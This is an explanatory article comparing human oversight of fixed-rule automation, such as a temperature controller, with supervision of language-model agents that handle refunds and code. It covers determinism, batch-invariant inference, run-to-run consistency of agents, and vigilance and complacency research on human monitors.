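# Overseeing and verifying automation with unpredictable outputs, compared with deterministic automation

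## Automation, the people who supervise it, and what checking means

Automation is the use of machines and computers to do work that people would otherwise do. It rarely removes people altogether. Someone who no longer turns a valve by hand still chooses the temperature, notices when the machinery runs hot and takes over when it breaks down. This remaining work is supervision, or oversight, and it ranges from glancing at a dial to reviewing finished work line by line.

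For most of the history of automation, people supervised machines that followed fixed rules. An autopilot or a plant controller responds to the same readings in the same way, and its designers can define a correct response in advance. Language models, which came into wide use in the 2020s, produce fluent text and can take actions through other software. But they can handle the same task differently from one attempt to the next, and many of their tasks have no single right answer.

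### From doing a task to supervising it

The job of supervising automation developed its modern form as computers took over the moment-to-moment control of aircraft, power stations and chemical plants. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, called this job supervisory control, by analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general instructions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries of the results. A plant operator works with a computer in much the same way.

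In their account, the operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, but it may be a long time before the operator applies a lesson to the next plan. Sheridan's short note *Automation* makes diagnosis a separate step between monitoring and intervening, in which the operator has to work out what has gone wrong.

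An operator who monitors and controls a plant through a computer gains time but loses direct contact with the work, and cannot follow every event in the plant. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the system to provide only the information needed for a decision and to alert the operator to conditions that may require action.

The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for staff at nuclear facilities, states that automatic control does not relieve operators of responsibility for the facility. Staff check the control systems periodically, and if one fails, the operator must be able to run the process by hand. The handbook adds that an operator who understands how a control system works is usually better able to tell whether it is working properly.

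### Forms of supervision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a deliberate activity with two parts, monitoring and intervening. Monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches the supervisor, who notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires a person with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is still available and would still help. Supervisors can arrange monitoring and intervening in several ways, which differ mainly in when the supervisor looks and what the supervisor can still change.

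A supervisor may watch a process while it runs continuously and step in when they see trouble. This helps only if some time passes between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

Approval instead requires a person to agree before the machine acts. If the machine proposes a payment, for example, no money moves until someone approves it. The person has a chance to stop every mistake, but must decide on every proposal.

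Review of finished work ideally happens before anyone relies on the result. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a particular patient. Review and approval often overlap, since the reviewer's signature may also release the work.

An auditor checks a sample of past cases. This usually comes too late to help those cases, but it can change how the machine handles later ones. Some faults also show up only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues mention gradual decline in a model's performance and unfair treatment of a group of people, which a supervisor may be unable to see in any single decision.

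### A controller that holds a temperature

The Department of Energy handbook describes a simple piece of plant automation. Oil lubricates a machine and carries away its heat. The hot oil then flows through tubes in a cooler, and cold water runs around them. A sensor measures the temperature of the oil leaving the cooler, and a controller compares it with the desired temperature, the setpoint. If the oil is too hot, the controller opens a valve so that more water flows and cools the oil.

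In the simplest continuous version, known as proportional control, the valve moves in proportion to the gap between reading and setpoint. The handbook describes an instrument on which a change of 50°F drives the valve through its whole travel, so each degree moves it by 2%. Suppose that the setpoint is 120°F and that the valve stands half open at that temperature. The complete rule is then:

valve opening (in %) = 50 + 2 × (oil temperature − 120)

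The rule holds until the valve is fully open or fully shut. Oil at 125°F always gives an opening of 60%, whoever the operator is. More elaborate controllers also account for how long a gap has lasted, so their output depends on a stored value as well as the current reading. The same reading and stored value still produce the same valve position.

The operator sees this on a small panel. One indicator shows the setpoint, and a needle beside it shows how far the actual temperature is above or below. A meter shows the command the controller is sending to the valve, and a switch lets the operator take manual control. An error here clearly means that the oil's temperature is outside its permitted band (say 110°F to 130°F) or that the valve is moving the wrong way for the temperature on the dial.

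Such errors usually become apparent without anyone looking for them. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the usual layers of protection. Alarms alert the operator when a reading leaves its normal limits. Trips act automatically, for instance by shutting down equipment, when a reading passes a point that designers set to keep the process within safe limits. Interlocks block control actions that could create a hazard. The guidance also calls for written instructions for each safety-related alarm, with a response that is simple and always the same.

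The controller can still fail in ways the panel doesn't show. If the sensor sticks at 120°F, the needle stays in the middle while the oil heats up. Plants deal with this by testing equipment on a schedule and by keeping protective systems independent enough of the controller that one fault does not disable both.

### An agent that pays refunds and writes code

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next token is to follow a given text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for these calculations by adjusting a vast number of numerical weights to fit examples.

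The controller outputs one number between 0 and 100, while a language model has an enormous range of possible outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calculates that a model with 50,000 possible tokens could produce about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of only twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish that a good model would hardly ever produce, but there are still far too many sensible ones for anyone to list.

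An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it plans, uses tools, receives the results and acts again. On each pass, software assembles the model's input from the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and a description of the available tools. The model then generates text, which the software converts into an action, such as a search in a customer database. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the record before the next pass begins.

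An online shop might give one agent two duties. It answers customers who want refunds, with tools to look up orders, pay refunds, issue credit and pass a case to a human colleague. It also repairs the shop's software by reading and editing the code, running tests and submitting a pull request, a proposed change that a human programmer can inspect before it joins the main code.

A customer writes that a $180 coat arrived with a broken zip. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an automated support agent may begin with a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account first in another, and recommend that a person take the case in a third. All three could be reasonable ways to begin, so a difference between two runs does not show that either is wrong. Random choice among likely tokens is one reason for the variation, among others. Similarly, a coding agent that tries to fix the same fault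 twice may inspect different files and produce repairs with different designs.

The shop can use every form of supervision on this agent. A manager might watch live conversations, approve any refund above $200 and go through a hundred closed cases each week, while a programmer reviews every pull request. They mostly see text: the reply to the customer, a log of the tools the agent used and the proposed code. They have no equivalent of the needle, because no instrument measures how far a reply is from the right one.

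Ordinary software can catch some of the agent's errors, such as a refund that exceeds the price of the coat or new code that fails its tests. Other errors take knowledge or judgement to recognise. The agent might tell a customer that returns are open for 30 days when the policy allows 60. Or it might fix a bug that charges tax twice on gift cards by removing the tax from every sale, and the tests will pass if they cover only gift cards.

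How an error is found then depends on who has a reason to look for it. A customer who wrongly loses $180 will probably complain, but one who receives $180 too much may not, in which case the mistake goes unnoticed until an audit or the yearly accounts. A reviewer who reads the change closely may catch the missing tax, or the shop may hear about it from the tax office.

### What checking means

Engineers divide checking into separate jobs, and the words for them have fairly settled meanings. The figures here are invented for illustration.

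| Term | Meaning | The controller | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement of what a system must do, precise enough to judge an output by | Oil leaves the cooler at 110°F to 130°F | No refund exceeds the price that the customer paid |
| Verification | Showing that a system or an output meets its specification | Engineers vary the heat load and record that the oil stays in the band | A program compares each refund with the sales record |
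| Validation | Showing that the specification is what is really needed | Engineers confirm that the machine runs well with oil in that band | Managers check that customers with fair claims get their money |
| Failure probability | The chance that a system fails on an input drawn from its real use | The emergency trip fails on 1 in 1,000 real demands | The agent mishandles 3 in 1,000 real requests |

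People often confuse verification with validation. *Validation vs. Verification*, a page of systems-engineering guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration, distinguishes them by two questions, "Did we build the system correctly?" for verification and "Did we build the right system?" for validation. A product can pass one test and fail the other. An agent that follows a shop's refund policy exactly meets its specification, but if the policy doesn't cover parcels lost in the post, the shop will still treat some customers badly.

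Verification can apply to a whole system or a single output. The *Product Verification* chapter of NASA's engineering handbook deals mainly with systems. Engineers show by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that a design meets every requirement. They do this only once unless the design changes, however many copies they build. Each copy then gets a smaller set of acceptance tests to catch manufacturing faults. Checking every refund against the sales record verifies outputs, and that work grows with the number of refunds.

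Failure probability measures the risk of failure that remains after checking. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as most emergency trips, HSE uses the probability of failure on demand. For equipment that acts more often or works continuously, it uses the number of failures per hour, and it does not accept claims of fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. HSE also assigns a failure probability to the person who supervises the machine. In a well-designed system, it typically assumes that the operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or at best one in a hundred.

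The phrase "drawn from its real use" matters in the definition because an error rate applies only to requests like the ones used to measure it. For a shop with 2,000 requests a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 means six mishandled cases a day. If the shop starts selling plane tickets, the old rate is little help in predicting how often the new requests will be mishandled.

Sheridan and Hennessy called the ability to predict the consequences of actions fundamental to the notion of control. Much ordinary practice with the temperature controller depends on that ability. Engineers can set alarm limits in advance, write down one response to each alarm, and verify a design once before building many copies. An operator who knows how the valve should move can tell when it moves wrongly. The refund agent is much less predictable, and people already have to supervise systems like it. Which parts of oversight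 depend on the machine behaving predictably, and what can replace them when it does not?

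## Determinism, repeatability and predictability

Determinism, repeatability and predictability are different properties. The temperature controller is easy to supervise and always gives the same output for the same reading, but this doesn't show that its consistency makes it easy to supervise, or that the refund agent would be just as easy to supervise if its outputs stopped varying.

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same, which depends only on the machine. It is repeatable if it gives the same result when a user repeats the conditions they can control. It is predictable if a particular person knows enough to say beforehand what it will do or where it will fail.

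### Four cases

A home thermostat might turn the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C. Between those temperatures it leaves the heating as it was, so its output depends on a stored state as well as the reading. It is deterministic, and a user can repeat its behaviour by letting the room cool again. Anyone who knows the two thresholds can predict it. But if the owner has programmed a lower temperature from eleven at night, a guest who doesn't know this won't expect the change.

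A fair die is the reverse. Nobody can repeat or predict a single throw, but 600 throws will produce about 100 sixes, and the count will fall between 82 and 118 about 95% of the time. A casino can run a business on the predictability of many throws.

A deterministic program can be unpredictable if it is chaotic. For example, a program can start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). The same starting number on the same computer always gives the same sequence. But a small difference between two starting numbers roughly doubles at each step, so two sequences that begin a millionth apart are unrelated after about twenty steps. Someone who knows the rule exactly, but the starting number only to six decimal places, can't predict the value at step fifty.

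A language model with a fixed seed is much like that program. The seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. If the seed and everything else stay fixed, the model produces the same reply word for word. No one can work out that reply without running the model, although people who have used it for a while can roughly predict its tone and usual mistakes.

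| Case | Deterministic | Repeatable | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, for someone who knows its settings |
| Fair die | Not in practice | No | Totals over many throws, but no single throw |
| Chaotic program | Yes | Yes, from exactly the same start | Only a few steps ahead |
| Language model with a fixed seed | Yes, if all else is equal | Only if the user controls all else | Roughly in style, and in error rates over many requests |

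Knowing how often a system will err is useful for oversight, even when individual errors can't be predicted. A shop that knows its agent mishandles 3 requests in 1,000 can set money aside for the mistakes, but it can't use that rate to decide which refund to look at.

### From scores to a different action

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every possible next token. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a support agent with only four options, each treated as a single token. The agent can look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case to a person (1.35), ask the customer a question (1.0), or deny the request (−1.0).

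A formula known as softmax turns scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of option i and T is a setting called the temperature, then

probability of option i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all options j)

At T = 1, the four exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 19.13. Looking up the order therefore has a probability of 12.18 ÷ 19.13, or 63.7%. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the highest score, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

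| | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.5 | 1.35 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability at T = 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| Probability at T = 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| Probability at T = 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Randomness first enters when the software picks a token. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, giving each option one as long as its probability. It then draws a pseudo-random number and takes the option whose interval contains it. At T = 1, looking up the order occupies the interval from 0 to 0.637, and escalation the interval from 0.637 to 0.839. A draw of 0.41 therefore leads to looking up the order, and a draw of 0.70 sends the case to a person. The same seed produces the same sequence of draws, so the choices repeat.

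Since each token affects the scores for the next, one different token can change all the later ones. In a chat, this may only change the wording, but in an agent, a few different characters can change the action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries look similar but return different lists of customers, and the agent uses whichever list it gets in its next step.

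The chance of at least one different choice also grows with the length of a task. If an agent faced five choices in a row, each with the probabilities above at T = 1, only about one run in ten would take the most likely option every time (0.637⁵ ≈ 0.10). Many of the other runs might still succeed.

### Where variation enters

Sampling is the best-known source of variation, but there are others in the system around the model. Hydari and Iqbal sort them into six layers. The last is the business outcome, where variation from the other five ends up. The examples here apply their layers to the shop.

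| Layer | Example | What an exact repeat would take |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | A draw of 0.70 instead of 0.41 | The same model, input, settings and pseudo-random numbers |
| Model computation and serving | A busy server changes the scores slightly | Control over hardware, software versions and the grouping of requests |
| State and context | A search retrieves an older refund policy | A saved copy of everything that went into the model |
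| Parsing and orchestration | A timeout makes the software repeat a step | The same control software, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | The warehouse has logged the coat as returned since the last run | Recorded tool results or a frozen copy of the database |
| Business outcome | One run pays the refund and another refers the case | No setting can do this; the shop has to trace and measure whole runs |

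A seed affects only the sampling layer. Web pages can still change, and databases can still time out. If the agent found different stock records on its second attempt, that attempt wasn't a repeat of the first, and the difference between the two runs is little evidence about the model.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Many people try to make a model repeatable by setting its temperature to zero. The sampling formula would then divide by zero, so software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, without a random draw. Commercial services still return different answers to the same question at this setting.

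Part of the explanation is that computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230 and loses each further 4 in the same way, so the total is 1,230. Adding in pairs, it gets 1,230 and 8, and their sum of 1,238 rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits, which makes each rounding error smaller, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for each token.

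The order changes because servers process requests from many users in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a graphics chip that has to add four numbers for one request. If the request is alone, the chip splits the sum into two halves to keep its processors busy, then combines the results. If three other requests arrive at the same time, the processors are already busy, so each one adds all the numbers for one request from start to finish. The result for the same request can therefore differ in its last digits, depending on how many other requests are processed with it.

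A common explanation for nondeterminism in language model output was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that this was mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same chip, gave identical results. A server that receives the same set of requests will also give the same replies. But a customer controls only one of those requests, so the server isn't repeatable from the customer's side even though it is deterministic.

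Usually a change in the last digits makes no difference, because one token scores well above the others. When two tokens are nearly tied, the change can reverse their order. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

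That difference is harmless, but others change an answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server running the open-source program SGLang, and its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%).

Batches are not the only cause of differing outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) removed their effect by sending requests one at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed, then tested the effect of a cache on eighty multi-turn tool-use tasks. Servers use this kind of cache to store calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. Agents rely heavily on such caches because they resend their whole history at every step.

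Repeated runs matched in every token with the cache off, but with it on, a small model took a different course from the uncached version in 37.4% of tasks. This rose to 82.5% when the same model ran with its weights compressed to four bits each, as people often do on their own computers. Restoring the cache to its earlier contents made the runs match again, so this server too was deterministic given its state, but that state wasn't part of the request and nothing reset it by default. On a separate set of school maths problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

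### The price of repeatability

The remedy for batch effects, called batch invariance, is to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change raised the time to produce 1,000 replies by about 60%, from 26 to 42 seconds. Before the researchers improved one of the new routines, the test took 55 seconds.

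Others have since reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. SGLang also ties the pseudo-random draws to a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable above temperature zero as well. A model can therefore give varied replies across seeds and still reproduce any one of them.

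The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has varied a lot with the set-up. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where one request that needed repeatability forced its whole batch through slower routines and cut the server's output by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured performance losses of up to 74% from batch-invariant routines on large models. Their system keeps most of the fast routines and pads every batch to the same size while the model is generating text. In one test, a step that took 19.4 milliseconds on a standard server took 88.4 with batch-invariant routines and 32.6 with padding.

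By November 2026, making replies repeatable slowed the server only slightly in the best case. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server chooses between routines according to batch size. They fixed the choices in advance. Time per token was then 1.04 to 1.17 times that of a standard server, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a leading Chinese model, also describes batch-invariant routines with minimal overhead. These tests used different models, hardware and measures of speed, so their results can't be compared exactly, but lost speed is now a much weaker reason to accept varying replies than it was in 2025.

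The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues holds only for the same weights, settings, hardware and software. It does not extend to a different type of chip or a new version of the routines. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) similarly reports that results matched bit for bit when the hardware, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed fixed, but that major updates to the software libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1 to 5%. Customers of commercial services usually can't keep any of these conditions fixed.

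### Two agents that succeed equally often

Variation in wording matters less to a supervisor than variation in whether the task succeeds. Run-to-run consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome, success or failure, and an average success rate does not show it.

Two agents can both average an 80% success rate on ten tasks in different ways. Agent A always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the other two, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time. If each agent attempts every task five times, agent A solves 80% of the tasks on all five attempts, but agent B solves only about 33% (0.8⁵). If one success in five attempts is enough, agent A still scores 80%, but agent B scores over 99.9%.

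Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a score that captures this difference. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p). That is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when success is a coin toss. Dividing by the maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) ÷ 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

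which they average over all tasks. Agent A has p = 1 on eight tasks and p = 0 on two, and each contributes 1, so its score is 1. Agent B has p = 0.8 throughout, and its score is 0.6², or 0.36.

In practice p is unknown, so the researchers estimate it from five attempts. This makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is, because five attempts often come out more alike than the underlying chances would suggest. On average, Agent B would score about 0.49 this way, and an agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0.2 instead of zero. The measure also gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task every time, so it means little without the success rate.

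Suppose these agents work for the shop, and the ten tasks are ten equally common kinds of refund request. Out of 1,000 requests, each agent mishandles 200. Agent A mishandles every request of two kinds, say gift cards and partly returned sets. The manager can discover this by trying one request of each kind, then send those 200 requests to the staff and leave the other 800 to the agent. Agent B mishandles 20 of every 100 requests of each kind. Sorting requests by kind won't isolate these errors, so the manager has to check all 1,000 outputs to catch all 200. Checking a random 100 would catch about 20 errors and miss about 180.

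Agent B's one advantage is that retrying may help, whereas it does nothing for agent A. If failures are harmless and can be detected reliably, two attempts bring agent B's success rate to 96% and three bring it to 99.2%. This could make agent B the better one for repairing code that has thorough tests. Retrying helps less with refunds, because the money has already left the account.

Repairs to agent B are also harder to check. A failed request will succeed four times in five when rerun, even if nothing has changed, so a useless repair will usually appear to have worked. To bring the chance of being misled below 5%, a programmer needs to see fourteen successes in a row, compared with one for agent A.

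The manager can use agent A's consistency only if the failing requests have something in common that a person can recognise. If the failures depended on some obscure combination of words in the customer's message, agent A would be like the chaotic program, perfectly consistent, but the manager would still have no idea which request it would get wrong next.

### How consistent real agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and combine the results. τ-bench simulates customer service requests for refunds, changes and cancellations. Earlier work had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature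 to zero, except for reasoning models, whose temperature users can't set and which ran with their makers' defaults.

Consistency was low throughout. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and the newest models were not reliably better than older ones on both benchmarks. Over two years of releases, success rates rose much faster than a combined reliability score, which includes consistency, robustness and how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a problem and so vary more between them. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

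They point out that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use, since agents sometimes need a higher temperature to reach their best success rate. The results also come from one set of control software per benchmark, and 26 tasks is a small number.

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on longer, professional work in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They ran five agents five times each on 50 tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, which sorts results into pass, partial and fail. The share of tasks whose category changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a larger series of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

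Most real agents seem to be a mixture of A and B. In the 87-task series, 78% of the variance in Sonnet's scores came from differences between tasks, and the rest from differences between runs of the same task. The between-task share would be 100% for agent A and zero for agent B. Scores on the typical task hardly varied between runs, but scores on about a quarter of the tasks varied a great deal. This mixture is better for a supervisor than agent B, provided that repeated trials can show which tasks are erratic.

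Five runs don't settle that question very firmly. The 50 tasks in the smaller series came from the same 87, and the settings were identical, but Sonnet was unstable on 25% of tasks in the larger series and 46% in the smaller. At the larger series' rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks would have been unstable, rather than 23.

Sediqin and colleagues also examined public results from Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. They found that 68 of 180 recorded passes failed at least once in five runs, including 21 of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from autumn 2026. Recorded passes tended to be the agents' better runs. This is to be expected, because runs selected for their success will include some lucky ones, and that luck doesn't carry over to other runs. A company that buys an agent after one impressive demonstration likewise risks having seen a lucky run.

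### Would removing randomness remove the problem?

An engineer might argue that language models are hard to oversee because the same input gives different outputs. On this view, engineering can make the same input give the same output, and so can make overseeing language models about as manageable as overseeing conventional automation.

The claim about engineering is largely right for the model itself, as the batch-invariant servers show, but only partly right for an agent. Testers can record tool results and freeze a copy of the order database, but the shop can't freeze the live database while taking orders.

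The claim about why oversight is hard is weaker, because a supervisor rarely sees the same input twice. Two customers with broken zips will use different words and have different order numbers, so a guarantee that identical inputs give identical outputs doesn't cover the second customer. This hardly matters for the temperature controller, because similar readings give similar outputs. An engineer can test it at a few temperatures and infer its outputs at the others, but nobody can do that for a language model.

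Rabanser and colleagues tested how much rewording a request affects agents' performance. They had a model paraphrase each task five times without changing its meaning, then divided the agents' success rate on the paraphrases by their success rate on the original wording. Most recent models lost little on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that customer service tasks allow only a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can lead to an entirely different search. Surprisingly, the same agents coped well with broken tools and rearranged data. The measure probably understates the effect of rewording, since an agent that failed different tasks after the rewording, but no more of them, would get a perfect score. A deterministic model would always give the same answer to the same wording, but its answers to different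 wordings could still disagree.

A fixed seed also repeats errors. Suppose the shop fixes the seed for each of its ten test requests and runs agent B on them. If the agent passes eight and fails two, it will do so every time. Its consistency score rises from 0.36 to 1, and its results look like agent A's. But the two failures came from unlucky draws, not from kinds of request that the agent can't handle. A new request changes the token scores, so the same pseudo-random numbers select different tokens, and the agent again has an 80% chance of passing. The manager would therefore gain nothing by diverting those two kinds of request to the staff. Testing with several seeds would have revealed the problem.

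Determinism does help when inputs recur exactly, as some do, such as a standard question on a website. An agent whose answers vary can then treat people unfairly. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts and denies it on two. A deterministic agent would at least treat identical requests alike, and if its answer were wrong, the company could correct it once for everyone.

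The strongest reason to want repeatability is that it lets programmers replay errors. When the agent has paid a refund it shouldn't have, a programmer can run the same case again, change one thing and see whether the result changes. Without repeatability, the error may not come back, and a different result may be due to chance. Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs for replaying errors and for tests before release, where these runs can separate the effect of a new prompt or model version from random variation. LMSYS likewise recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. An auditor with matching equipment could also rerun a logged request to confirm that a provider used the model it named.

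Replay only works if the shop kept the full input, the tool results and the settings. It helps the programmer and the auditor, who examine past cases. The person approving the next refund has a request that no one has run before, and needs to know whether the agent tends to get this sort of case wrong. Determinism doesn't supply that knowledge. Operators of conventional machines have sometimes lacked it too, as when an autopilot did exactly what its designers had specified but surprised the pilots.

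## What studies of operators found about monitoring reliable automation

During the Second World War, psychologists began to study people who monitor machines. For about the next seventy years, those machines were radar sets, gauges and autopilots that followed fixed rules and worked most of the time. The people watching them still missed failures that were plainly visible on an instrument, so variable outputs can't be the only reason language models are hard to oversee.

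### Watching for rare signals

In 1943, Royal Air Force radar operators flew over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that this was partly to find the best length for a shift.

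Mackworth had observers watch a six-inch pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank face in regular steps, like the second hand of a clock. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observers had to report each double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book. This decline in people's detection of rare signals over time is called the vigilance decrement, and later experimenters found it in a wide range of tasks.

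*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay attention made no difference.

Someone who misses more signals may have become worse at telling a signal from the background, or merely less willing to report one when unsure. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations by counting false alarms as well. It measures sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from background, as

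d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 2.3% becomes −2. Suppose that an inspector catches 84% of faulty parts and wrongly rejects 2.3% of good ones. Sensitivity is then 1 − (−2) = 3. An hour later the inspector catches only 69% of the faulty parts, but wrongly rejects only 0.6% of the good ones. Sensitivity is now 0.5 − (−2.5), which is still 3. The inspector can see the faults as well as before, but wants more evidence before calling something a fault.

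Since 1963 psychologists have disagreed about whether the decrement comes from a shift towards caution or a loss of sensitivity. Many experiments found only the shift towards caution, but several that used a version of the clock test found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while. This reduces both hits and false alarms, and is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two changes.

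The growing caution may be partly rational, since people learn during a watch how rare the signals are. Observers detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so people who supervise more reliable automation, which fails less often, are likely to miss a larger share of its failures.

It is less clear how far these results apply to someone who reads an agent's work. A manager watching a live log of refunds is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, but a programmer reviewing a pull request works at their own pace and has to think about each change. Experiments with more demanding tasks gave conflicting results. When observers watched three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched up to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout.

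### An experiment with constant and variable reliability

Most supervisors have other work to do while they monitor a machine. Complacency means checking automation less than its real error rate warrants, usually after a run of successes. NASA was using the term to classify aircraft incidents in the 1970s, but clear experimental evidence of complacency came only in the early 1990s.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation on a PC. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the main experiment, in which 24 participants steered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while a computer monitored four gauges for them.

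In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved a pointer away from the middle of its gauge at unpredictable times. If the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed.

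The researchers varied how many malfunctions the computer missed.

| Schedule | Malfunctions missed by the computer in successive blocks | Average per block |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7, 7, 7, 7 … | 7 |
| Variable, starting high | 2, 7, 2, 7 … | 4.5 |
| Variable, starting low | 7, 2, 7, 2 … | 4.5 |

Half of the constant group had each reliability level, so the constant and variable groups faced the same number of failures on average. Their detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block. The variable group did better in every later block, and after the fourth it detected more than 80% of the failures. The averages usually quoted from the 1993 paper are 82% for variable reliability and 33% for constant. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant group then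 improved but still detected fewer failures than the variable group.

The two groups steered and managed fuel equally well, so the variable group's result did not come from neglecting its other work. They also responded equally fast. In a further test, when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently on either kind of schedule. People could see the faults, but with other tasks to do, the constant group apparently didn't look often enough.

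It is disputed whether this was complacency. The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that someone can check a gauge as often as they should and still miss a brief fault, so a low detection rate doesn't prove that anyone checked too little. But an ideal monitor would have checked more often on a computer that missed seven faults per block than on one that missed two, and so would have caught a larger share of the faults it missed. Detection rates did not differ significantly between the two halves of the constant group. This is only weak evidence of complacency, because with 24 people on four schedules the researchers could easily have overlooked a moderate difference.

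### Would variable outputs keep people alert?

The experiment gives little support for the idea that a language model's variability would keep its supervisor alert. The variable schedules changed the failure rate from one ten-minute block to the next, but the timing of individual failures was unpredictable on all four schedules. People in the constant group became complacent even though they couldn't foresee the machine's next error.

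Agent B, which mishandles one request in five at random, would belong in the constant group, as would an agent that words every reply differently but keeps the same error rate. Varied wording might make the replies less dull to read, but it doesn't indicate how often the agent is wrong.

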